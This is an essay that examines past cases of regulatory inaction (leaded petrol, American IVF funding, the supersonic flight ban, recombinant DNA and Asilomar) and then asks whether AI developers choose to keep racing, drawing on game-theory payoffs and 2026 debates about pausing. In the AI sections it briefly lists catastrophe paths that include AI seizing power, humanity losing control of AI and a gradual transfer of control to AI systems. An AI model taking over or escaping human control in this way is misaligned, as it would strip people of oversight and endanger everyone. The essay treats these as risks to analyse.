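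In 1973, the EPA ordered refineries to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Ethyl Corporation sued and won before a panel of judges in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976. It held that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and did not require the agency to prove actual harm before regulating. The ruling ended Kehoe's rule for petrol, 51 years after he proposed it. The limit fell to a tenth of a gram per gallon in 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

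### What leaded petrol cost

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead exposure, or an average of 2.6 points each. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, at 5.9 points on average.

A loss of 5.9 IQ points may be hard to notice in one person, but across a population it greatly increases the number of people with very low scores. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and everyone loses 5.9 points, the share of people who score below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, would rise from about 2.3% to about 5.4%.

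These are estimates for a whole population. National surveys of lead in children's blood began only in 1976, so McFarland and colleagues inferred earlier levels from how much leaded petrol Americans burned, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. The total also includes lead from paint, pipes and other sources, although they consider petrol the dominant source for most of the period.

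A survey from 1976 to 1980 found that 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. American doctors now follow up any child above 3.5. Kovarik puts the average for children under six at 16.5 micrograms in the mid-1970s. By 1996 it had fallen to 3.6. Reductions in lead paint and in lead solder for food cans contributed, but the largest source to disappear was leaded petrol.

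The same three researchers later estimated the effects on mental health. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) reports that 151 million Americans lost some well-being. Reuben compares the effect on most of them to a low-grade fever, which makes life slightly harder without sending anyone to hospital.

Much of the damage came late. According to Nriagu, American manufacturers of the additive used just over 100,000 tons of lead a year in the early 1950s and more than 270,000 tons by the early 1970s. A year of delay therefore released more than two and a half times as much lead at the end of this period as at the beginning. The alternatives were also affordable. In 1996, the World Bank estimated that removing lead would save more than ten times as much in health care as the switch would cost.

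Self-interest explains most of the delay in acting on leaded petrol after 1926. The companies made large profits from lead, knew about substitutes and paid for the research that reassured the public. Status quo bias may have made their case easier to accept, since people can easily mistake the amount of lead that everybody has in their body for the amount they should have. Congress is harder to judge because, although it left federal officials without power over leaded petrol for decades, few voters were asking for change. Newspapers had widely reported the 1926 findings as showing that leaded petrol was safe, so most voters saw no reason to ask.

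### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins an egg and sperm outside the body. In the United States, one omission blocked publicly funded research on it while private clinics kept treating patients.

The US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) decided in 1975 that an ethics board must review every application for federal money to study IVF. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. The board published a report on IVF a year later. According to its preface, HEW regulations still barred any support for IVF research until the board had acted. Researchers therefore got no federal money by default.

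According to a later volume from the National Academies, the board concluded in 1979 that scientists could ethically study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. But the board had not approved any specific application when the government disbanded it in 1980. The Guttmacher Institute describes the result as a "de facto moratorium" on federal funding for IVF research. Pierre Soupart, a scientist at Vanderbilt University who had applied for a grant in 1977, died in 1981 without receiving the money.

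The rule that required the board's approval stayed in force after the board's mandate ended. If the rule had expired with the mandate, IVF proposals would have gone through the ordinary review for medical grants. A legislature that gives a temporary body the power to approve something should therefore also decide what happens to applications once that body is gone.

Private clinics did not need the board's approval because they did not use federal money. The first American IVF baby was born in Virginia in December 1981, and the industry grew quickly. *Expected advances in human fertility treatments and their likely translational consequences* describes the government's approach as mostly hands-off, apart from requiring annual reports. The reports followed from a 1992 law, also covered in *The need for regulation in the practice of human assisted reproduction*, that standardised how clinics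 reported their success rates. In Gitschier's interview *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, the Stanford law professor Hank Greely agrees that the American industry is almost entirely unregulated.

The government did intervene when some clinics tried a more unusual procedure, injecting material from young donors' eggs into the eggs of older patients. In 2001, the FDA claimed authority over such procedures, and clinics then needed its permission to study them. *Expected advances in human fertility treatments* reports that this made the research too expensive for the clinics.

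Britain, by contrast, passed a law in 1990 that created a public authority to license all forms of assisted reproduction, although *The embryo as moral work object* notes that agreement came only after nearly a decade of political turmoil. Scientists there could use public money to study early embryos, and clinics had to undergo inspection.

The harm caused by the American approach is hard to estimate. Patients paid for treatments that clinics had improved partly by trial and error, with little public research on safety. Because doctors often transferred several embryos at once, more than a third of American IVF births in the late 1990s involved twins or triplets, who are more likely to be premature. A regulator could have limited this practice, but about a quarter of British IVF births were still multiple in 2008, after 17 years of licensing, so the absence of a regulator explains only part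 of the problem. American patients also had a financial reason to ask for several embryos, since many paid for each attempt themselves.

Inaction also had benefits. By 2018, IVF had led to more than 8 million births worldwide, according to *Revisiting selected ethical aspects of current clinical in vitro fertilization (IVF) practice*, and American clinics contributed many of them. If Congress had been forced to write an IVF law in 1980, it might have severely restricted the clinics.

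The lapse lasted more because of abortion politics than forgetfulness. The National Academies' *Fetal Research and Applications* (1994) describes how, in the 1980s, the government dismantled most of its public process for debating such questions, in a climate influenced by antiabortion sentiment. Congress set up a new ethics committee, which met twice before its parent board deadlocked over abortion. An official who opposed embryo research needed only to appoint nobody, rather than propose a ban and defend it.

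Congress removed the requirement for the board's approval in 1993, a change that *The Case of the Missing Moratorium*, from the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, criticizes. Public funding still did not follow. In 1994, President Clinton refused to fund the creation of embryos for research, and since 1996 Congress has renewed a yearly ban on funding research that creates or destroys embryos. When politicians had to decide, they chose a policy close to the one the lapse had produced. This suggests that the lapse lasted so long partly because enough powerful people were content with it.

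### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground usually hear as a boom. In 1964, the FAA arranged 1,253 of these booms over Oklahoma City in six months to find out whether residents would get used to them. By the end, about a quarter said they could not. In 1968, Congress told the agency to control aircraft noise, including sonic booms. In 1973, the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land without special permission.

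The ban on supersonic flight was reasonable at the time. Concorde, the British and French airliner, made a loud boom at its cruising speed, and nobody knew how to build a quiet supersonic airliner. A speed limit was also much easier to enforce than a noise limit.

Since then, engineers have found ways to make supersonic flight quieter. In 2003, NASA and its partners showed that changing the shape of a fighter jet softened its sonic boom. NASA has since built the X-59, a research aircraft that first flew in October 2025. Its designers aim for about 75 decibels on the ground, compared with about 105 for Concorde. As a rule of thumb, a sound seems half as loud when it drops by 10 decibels, so the X-59 should sound about an eighth as loud as Concorde.

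Another method depends on the weather. Sound travels faster through the warm air near the ground than through the cold air higher up, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends. If an aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound, its boom can turn back before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American company, demonstrated this with a small test aircraft in early 2025.

The 1973 rule applied to quiet supersonic aircraft just as it had to Concorde, because it limited speed rather than noise. This is a kind of policy drift in which a rule comes to cover too much. We can apply a version of the reversal test by imagining that there was no ban in 2025 and that airliners were already crossing the country quietly at slightly more than the speed of sound. Hardly anyone would then have suggested controlling noise with a speed limit instead of a noise limit. So the speed limit no longer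 reflected a judgement that people would make afresh.

The FAA could have replaced the speed limit with a noise standard at any time. In 2018, Congress told the agency to review the limit every two years, starting in 2020, but the limit stayed in place.

Few people had a strong reason to press for change. A manufacturer would hesitate to spend billions of dollars on an aircraft that could not fly at full speed between New York and Los Angeles. Without such an aircraft, the FAA had little noise data on which to base a new standard, and no large company was complaining about the old one. People who lived under flight paths benefited from the ban and might have objected to any change.

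The harm done by this inertia is uncertain. Boom Supersonic says its planned airliner could cut up to 90 minutes from a flight across the country. But supersonic travel also failed for other reasons. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the final ban, and oil prices rose sharply later that year. The ban also had unintended benefits. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated in 2018 that new supersonic airliners would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary ones.

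In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and set an interim standard based on noise. The order could not itself repeal the ban, because the ban is a regulation that the FAA must change through its own procedures. The order also had no equivalent of a hammer clause, so if the FAA missed the early December 2025 deadline, the speed limit would stay in force. The order gave the FAA until 6 December 2026 to propose a permanent noise standard to replace the 1973 rule, and until June 2027 to adopt one.

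Of the cases here, this one comes closest to plain inertia. The original ban was a reasoned decision, and interests on both sides were fairly weak for most of the following half-century. Status quo bias among officials may explain the delay, but an agency with limited staff can also sensibly put off writing a noise standard for aircraft that do not exist.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Other scientists worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed how to make bacteria copy foreign DNA, which put similar experiments within reach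 of many other laboratories.

No government required a permit for recombinant DNA research. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers around the world to defer two kinds of experiment until they better understood the hazards or had a way to prevent the spread of dangerous organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria.

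In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead under safeguards that matched the estimated risk. For riskier work, these included special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments would remain off limits. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines for everyone it funded.

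The scientists had therefore changed the default. Before the letter, a researcher could simply begin either kind of experiment. During the halt, everyone was expected to wait. Under the guidelines, a researcher could proceed only with the required safeguards.

Several circumstances made this possible. Relatively few laboratories had the necessary skills, so the scientists who wrote the letter knew many of the people they needed to persuade. NIH could withdraw grants from anyone who broke its guidelines. Little money was at stake in 1974, since Genentech, the first large company to use the technique, was not founded until April 1976. Researchers also had a personal reason for caution, because laboratory workers would probably have been the first to fall ill.

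The halt also applied only to the experiments named in the 1974 letter, and it came with a plan for ending it. The letter called for an international meeting early the following year, so scientists who disliked the halt could expect a decision within months. The lead committee of 1926 had also called for more research, but it had no date for a new decision and no control over who would fund the research.

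Commercial competition soon strained the guidelines. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The guidelines did not legally bind private companies, although many said they would follow them. If the discovery had come ten years later, with investors already waiting for products, a voluntary halt would have been much harder to arrange.

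### What critics say about Asilomar

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy in private. Most of the people who decided how much risk was acceptable wanted to do the experiments. Journalists and a few lawyers attended, but hardly anyone represented laboratory technicians, neighbours or the wider public.

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting also left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that the meeting reduced a broad social question to a technical one about keeping organisms inside laboratories. The organisers had practical reasons for leaving these subjects out, since the participants could not have settled them in a few days. But governments did not hold a similar meeting on them later, and Asilomar's success made it easier to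 treat the matter as closed.

Self-interest may have contributed to the scientists' caution. On the third evening, lawyers warned them that they could be liable for injuries, and many of the scientists feared that Congress would write stricter rules if they did not produce their own. This suggests that scientists are more likely to restrain themselves when they expect others to step in if they don't.

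Other critics thought the scientists had been too cautious. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret the halt and considered the dangers imaginary. Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had done countless experiments since Asilomar without a reported incident. That is good evidence that the work was safe under the guidelines, but it doesn't show whether the early safeguards were necessary. NIH began to relax them in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the risks were lower than people had feared. Some research had been delayed for a few years, which is a modest loss if the danger might have been real.

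In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to halt the riskier recombinant DNA experiments while a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, studied them. After several months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the research with a few safeguards beyond those of the National Institutes of Health, and the council agreed. Public involvement did not have to end the research, although one panel in a university city is limited evidence of what would happen elsewhere.

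### What four chosen cases can and cannot show

A single case can disprove a general claim. Leaded petrol shows that a company's promise to withdraw a harmful product may not protect the public, and recombinant DNA shows that competing researchers can sometimes agree to wait. Cases can also show how inaction works in detail, as when a rule outlives the only body able to grant permission under it. Deep-sea mining and the American bar on spaceflight safety rules provide similar details.

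But four cases cannot show how often inaction turns out badly, especially when someone picked them for being interesting. Suppose governments leave 100 new technologies alone and 5 of them do serious harm. If historians write about 4 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones, two-thirds of the histories will be about harmful technologies, even though only 5% of the technologies were harmful.

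Historians have little reason to write about a government's decision not to license a harmless product, such as the zip fastener, because there is usually nothing to investigate. When a government ignores a dangerous product, there are victims, lawsuits and official inquiries to write about.

Needless restriction also leaves few records. Historians can document the patients who took thalidomide, but they can't identify the people who would have flown on an airliner that no company designed. The ban on overland supersonic flight is an unusual case because Concorde gave people a clear idea of what the ban prevented. When a rule stops a technology much earlier, even the technology's supporters may not know what they have lost.

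In a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless precaution and concluded that only four were false alarms. This is useful evidence against the claim that regulators constantly overreact to harmless technologies. But the result depends on which cases the critics mentioned, and it provides little information about harmless technologies that governments were right to leave alone.

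The four cases also cannot show what would have happened otherwise. If Congress had banned leaded petrol in 1926, refiners might have used alcohol, which was much safer, or benzene, which causes leukaemia. If the ethics board had survived, opponents of embryo research might have filled it with people who refused every application. Estimates of the damage from lead are unusually good because scientists could measure lead in blood, but even these estimates cover only the harm that occurred. To work out how much harm a ban would have prevented, one would have to subtract the harm a substitute would have done.

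A fairer study would choose its cases before knowing how they ended. Researchers could list every technology that a scientific academy or public health agency warned about between, say, 1925 and 1975, and record what governments did and what happened over the next 50 years. This would give a rough estimate of how often governments were wrong to ignore a warning and how often they were wrong to heed one. The study would still miss harmful technologies that nobody had warned about.

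## Is continuing the AI race a choice?

The biologists who postponed some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 knew they could have continued. People who build AI often say competition gives them no choice but to continue. If so, it would be unfair to blame them for racing, but a government could still change the conditions under which they compete.

The argument that they do have a choice goes like this:

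1. A developer or a government could slow down.
2. Someone who could stop doing something, but goes on doing it, has chosen to go on.
3. Anyone who chooses to put other people at risk owes them a justification.
4. Developers and governments that race therefore owe one.

This conclusion is fairly modest, because someone can accept all four steps and still think that AI developers have a good justification. An ambulance driver who speeds through a town has one, even though the speeding puts pedestrians at risk.

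One premise of the argument is that racing puts people at risk, and some leading developers agree. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a similar warning from OpenAI's chief scientist.

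### Slowing one's own work and slowing the race

Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an essay in which Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. One aim was to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

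A frontier developer can slow its own work, but it may not be able to slow the race. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes two ways for a developer to hold back alone. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead" by spending its extra months on safety without falling behind. A developer can also drop out of the race and accept that others will overtake it.

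A developer that uses up its lead by slowing down gains only as much time as the lead itself. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month. A developer that drops out of the race can take as long as it likes and publish safety research for everyone to use, but the remaining companies keep creating the risks that worried it.

Most people who fear the race want everyone to slow down, but no single developer can make that happen. A national government can come closer, because it can bind every company in its territory. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about domestic law than about agreements between countries, where nobody has a similar power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting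 people keep using today's safe AI applications. Inspectors could probably track large clusters of chips, but they would find it much harder to detect research into better algorithms. As algorithms improve, any chips hidden from inspectors become more useful.

People often confuse a mutual pause with a unilateral one. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of this with an imaginary dialogue. A supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models, and the opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead. The opponent never raises the real reasons to doubt a mutual pause, such as the possibility that China would refuse or cheat.

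Even if one developer's restraint would change little, the developer also still has a choice. If ten factories dump waste into a river, each can stop its own dumping, even though the river will still be dirty. An AI developer might add that its rivals would take over its customers and researchers, so the total risk would hardly fall. If true, this could justify continuing, so it belongs under the third step of the argument and doesn't refute the first.

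Governments may lose the power to slow AI development. *The Closing Window* examines what could make restraint difficult or impossible later, including the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. A government that waits five years to decide may no longer have the choice. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that people rarely examine the option, and that some who think they might build a machine capable of taking over the world dismiss coordinating a large number of people as delusional.

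### Pressure and choice

AI developers who continue the race because of competition are still making a choice. They are much more like a lorry driver who speeds because a competitor delivers faster than one whose brakes have failed. The speeding driver could slow down, even if that meant losing the contract. Competitive pressure makes it harder for developers to slow down and, if strong enough, may excuse their decision to continue.

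But the decision may not be the chief executive's. If the board would dismiss any executive who slowed down, much of the choice is the board's, and some of it belongs to investors who would replace a board that allowed a slowdown. This spreads responsibility among more people without removing it.

Each new generation of frontier AI models needs a new budget, more chips and a start date for the training run, so somebody has to approve it. That makes it hard to believe that frontier AI development continues out of habit, the way someone might renew a subscription without thinking about it.

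### A game with two developers

People who say competition forces them to race usually mean that racing is the best response to what their rivals do. A simple game shows when this is true.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10. If both slow down, they share the prize and face no risk. If only one races, it takes the whole prize and creates a 10% risk of a disaster in which each developer loses L. If both race, they share the prize and the risk is 15%. The table gives the average result for one developer.

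| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows | 5 | −0.1L |
| It races | 10 − 0.1L | 5 − 0.15L |

If the rival slows, racing is better when L is below 50, because 10 − 0.1L is then more than 5. If the rival races, racing is better when L is below 100, because 5 − 0.15L is then more than −0.1L.

When L is below 50, each developer races whatever the other does. At L = 30, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and expect 0.5 each, although they would get 5 each if both slowed down.

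When L is between 50 and 100, each developer does best by copying the other. Suppose L is 70. If the rival slows, a developer gets 5 by slowing and 3 by racing. If the rival races, it gets −7 by slowing and −5.5 by racing. It is therefore stable for both to slow or for both to race, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. It should slow if it thinks the rival's chance of slowing is greater than 100/L − 1, which is 67% when L is 60 and 11% when L is 90.

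Above 100, each developer slows down whatever the others do, because joining a race that has already begun adds 5 percentage points of risk. At that level, the expected loss from the added risk exceeds half the value of the prize.

So whether racing is forced depends partly on what the developers believe about L. A developer who thinks it is 30 will race, and one who thinks it is 120 will slow down, even though both face the same technology. The size of the prize matters just as much. For a prize of P, the thresholds are 5P and 10P, so halving the prize to 5 lowers them to 25 and 50. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* raises the possibility that the prize is bad for everyone, whoever wins. In that case nobody would have a reason to race.

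The game also helps interpret what developers say. "We would stop if they stopped" is true only if the speaker believes that L is above 50. Below that, the developer would race even if its rival had stopped, so it can't blame the rival for its own decision to race. But it should still be willing to sign a binding agreement to slow down, because however small L is, both developers do better when both slow than when both race. A developer that refuses even a binding agreement must doubt that the others would keep it, expect to win much more than half the prize, or think there is hardly any risk.

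The game counts only the developers' own interests, but a disaster would also harm people who have no share in the prize. Even if we leave those people out, the developers' combined result is worse when both race (10 − 0.3L) than when only one does (10 − 0.2L). A developer that cared about the other's result as much as its own would therefore never join a race the other had started. So in the prisoner's dilemma, competition forces a developer to race only if that developer puts its own interests first.

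### What the recent models assume

Whether a country should race to build powerful AI depends on similar questions. In *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the race is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They identify four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
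- Whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- Some rival is racing already or probably will.

Someone who holds these assumptions will see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with payoffs of 4 for a country that races alone, 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both race, and 0 for a country that holds back while the other races.

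They accept all four assumptions at first and argue that racing is still too dangerous. They list five ways racing could cause a catastrophe: AI that seizes power, misuse of obedient AI, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of control to AI systems. These five paths depend on different assumptions, so rejecting one path gives little reason to reject the others. If they were independent and each had only a 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

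Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later question the assumptions, and this changes the game more. If winning would not bring domination, the loser keeps more. For example, if a lone racer in the game above gets 8 and the other developer gets 2, the thresholds fall from 50 and 100 to 30 and 60. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and point out that a country's own behaviour affects whether its opponent races.

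Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed model of two states, one of them ahead. Each can race towards superintelligence or adopt a moratorium on developing it. They find four situations:

| Name in the model | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other state races |
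| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

Three of these match the three ranges of L. Subversion arises because the states differ in strength. The stronger state will probably win anyway, so it can be careful, while the weaker state sees a small chance of overtaking it by cutting corners. As in the simpler game, a pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither state can then be confident of winning a sprint. The temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly equal in strength.

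Two assumptions strongly affect the model's results. Roussel and colleagues set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers, but those researchers were forecasting how AI would turn out, not comparing a race with a pause. The model also treats pausing as perfectly safe, but a pause may end, and building superintelligence after it could still go wrong. In the two-developer game, suppose that slowing together leaves a 5% risk instead of none. Racing against a rival that slows is then better whenever 10 − 0.1L is more than 5 − 0.05L. The lower threshold therefore rises from 50 to 100, and there is no longer a range in which each developer does best by copying the other. A pause is therefore much easier to justify to a self-interested state if it makes the technology almost completely safe.

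Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium on superintelligence currently looks limited, but they argue it is growing because people increasingly recognise the danger. Their evidence includes opinion polls and open letters from experts. This is only indirect evidence about the leaders of the two states, who matter most in the model. A moratorium would also have to be verifiable, and the model does not cover verification.

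Carlsmith reaches a similar view with a different example, in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival will rush anyway, you have a strong case for rushing. If it won't, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. In that case, if extinction has zero value, rushing is worthwhile only if a world led by your country would be at least 1.8 times as good as one that nobody dominated (0.9 ÷ 0.5). Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but each is tempted to chase a hare if the other might leave. Similarly, a country that assumes its rival will rush can cause the race it expected by rushing itself.

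Carlsmith does not claim that the real situation is a stag hunt. A government that thinks the risk is imaginary would race whatever others did and would refuse an agreement. The Chinese government's beliefs are therefore crucial to American policy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

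Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: the rival may win, the race may start a war, or humanity may lose control of AI. War could start because AI is harder to count than missiles. Two governments might each believe they were stronger, or one might fear that it would soon be unable to defend itself. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines. Others think countermeasures would keep the submarines hidden even from superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear could still make a state quick to fire.

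Their advice depends heavily on the judgement about China, and some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence backed by over $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is not national policy, but if China's policy changed, Amodei's estimate of the gap implies that the United States would have a year or less to react. The United States could follow much of the advice without settling the question, since better safety research and talks with China make sense either way.

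### The case for staying ahead

The two-developer game assumes that both developers are equally careful, but the best argument for racing starts from the assumption that they are not. Suppose that the rival is reckless and would create a 30% risk if it raced alone. If a careful developer also races, the risk falls to 15% because the careful developer sometimes wins. When the reckless rival races, the careful developer gets 5 − 0.15L by racing and −0.3L by slowing. Racing is therefore better for the careful developer for every value of L, and it is also better for everyone else because it lowers the risk.

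Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that if the leading AI companies stopped, trailing companies would catch up and take bigger risks. He reasons that monitoring models closely and delaying when something looks dangerous both cost money, which a company can afford if it has a lead and some market power. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

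The argument is sound if the company is more careful, if its presence makes the winner safer and not just faster, and if it slows down when the danger comes. Outsiders can check the first condition to some extent by comparing how companies test and secure their models. The second is harder to check, because a careful company may attract money and talent to the field and push its rivals to hurry. The third can't be checked until the danger comes, when the company will have investors who expect a return and perhaps only a few weeks' lead.

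In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) raises the more basic objection that every side can reason the same way. If two developers each think they are the careful one, both will race, and at least one will be wrong. Buterin thinks a company that races for humanity's sake does much the same thing as one that wants its own country to dominate. Some companies may be more careful than others, but a company's confidence in its own good intentions is weak evidence, because its rivals have the same confidence.

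If a rival would race because it underestimates the danger, the careful developer could achieve more by persuading it of the risk than by outrunning it. A reckless developer that understood its own 30% risk would not race alone once L was above about 17 (5 ÷ 0.3).

A developer that races only because of a rival should also stop when the rival no longer threatens to win. Saunders applies this test to the Manhattan Project in *Principles for the AGI Race*. Someone who joined to stop Hitler should have wanted to leave once Hitler was no longer likely to get an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason in 1944, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the first atomic test took place two months after Germany surrendered. An AI developer could make its justification more credible by stating in advance what would end the need to race.

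### Should one company pause alone?

In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay against a strategy he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the definition, under which a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and a country that takes alignment seriously should restrict AI even if others don't.

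Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he doubts that it will happen, so he wants to protect Plan C, his name for the alternatives. As Buterin summarises it, the companies that care most about alignment would race to build a lead. When AI was about to become really dangerous, they would pause together and work on making it safe, then release it just before less careful companies caught up. If the careful companies had already stopped, or their best safety researchers had quit, nobody could carry out the plan.

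In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one frontier developer announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if other developers don't follow. The company can first define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It can then work with others to strengthen the pause later.

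A developer loses much less by pausing temporarily than by dropping out. In the two-developer game with L = 70, each developer expects −5.5 when both race. Suppose one pauses, and if the other doesn't follow, it resumes, having lost 1. If the other does follow, its result rises to 5, a gain of 10.5. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the other follows is above about 9% (1 ÷ (1 + 10.5)).

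The condition can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. At L = 30, a developer would like to race against a rival that has stopped for good, but it gains much less from racing against one that will soon resume. Its realistic options are then for both to slow, which gives it 5, or for both to race, which gives it 0.5. This works only if the developer believes the rival will resume and can't win the race in the meantime. When AI is advancing very fast, a developer that pauses even briefly might lose.

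The developer that pauses also has to find out whether the others have followed. This can be unclear, for example if a competitor cancels its largest training run but keeps experimenting with smaller models. Irving uses this difficulty to argue against the idea that companies would agree to a conditional pause more readily than to a simple one. A conditional pause would commit them to acting on ambiguous evidence about other companies' intentions, which they are not used to doing. A company with a financial interest in resuming training would also be tempted to read that evidence in its own favour.

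Alexander and Irving disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is for the companies most concerned with alignment to arrange one among themselves. He accepts that they might fail to arrange it. Irving would let one company pause first, in the hope that others join. They still disagree mainly about whether a company that pauses first makes an agreement more likely, and how much of its lead it would lose if nobody joined.

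Alexander is persuasive about the extreme form of SURA. If every cautious company closed and every safety researcher quit, the remaining developers would be the ones least worried about the danger. His argument is much weaker against a reversible pause of a few weeks. Mowshowitz agrees that much of the hope may depend on what happens without a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks many of the actions Alexander opposes would help then too. Anthropic's six-week delay does not quite test Irving's plan, because the company did not make the length of the delay depend on what its competitors did.

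### Not building AI is also a choice

People who want faster progress can use the same argument in reverse. A government that stops AI development has also made a choice. If AI would have cured diseases, people will die who would otherwise have lived, so those who slow AI down also need to justify their choice. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. On this view, a pause might well become permanent, because AI progress depends on enormous investment that would be hard to restart.

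Others doubt that a pause would make AI safer. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general AI system to study and mostly did theory, which was poor preparation, according to the essay.

These are good reasons to ask supporters of a pause to justify it, and the previous argument does not exempt them. But anyone who accepts a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, as Foot did, will demand a stronger justification from a developer that trains a dangerous model than from one that declines to build it. This difference is a weaker defense for a government that bans AI than for a developer that declines to build it.

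Someone who rejects that moral difference can compare the results directly. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of extinction and that a pause would halve that risk. Suppose also that never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction, as wolajacy suggests. Building now gives an 80% chance of a good outcome. Pausing gives a 90% chance if development resumes, so pausing is better if the chance of it becoming permanent is below about 11% (1 − 0.8 ÷ 0.9).

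There is no clear historical estimate of the chance that a pause would become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes moratoria that were soon lifted, such as the 1974 halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, from those that became indefinite bans. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the danger of never restarting is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares rejecting a pause over this danger to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. The comparison is fair for a pause with an end date or a test for ending it. It works less well for a ban that a small group could keep in place by blocking any change, as happened for years with federal funding for IVF research.

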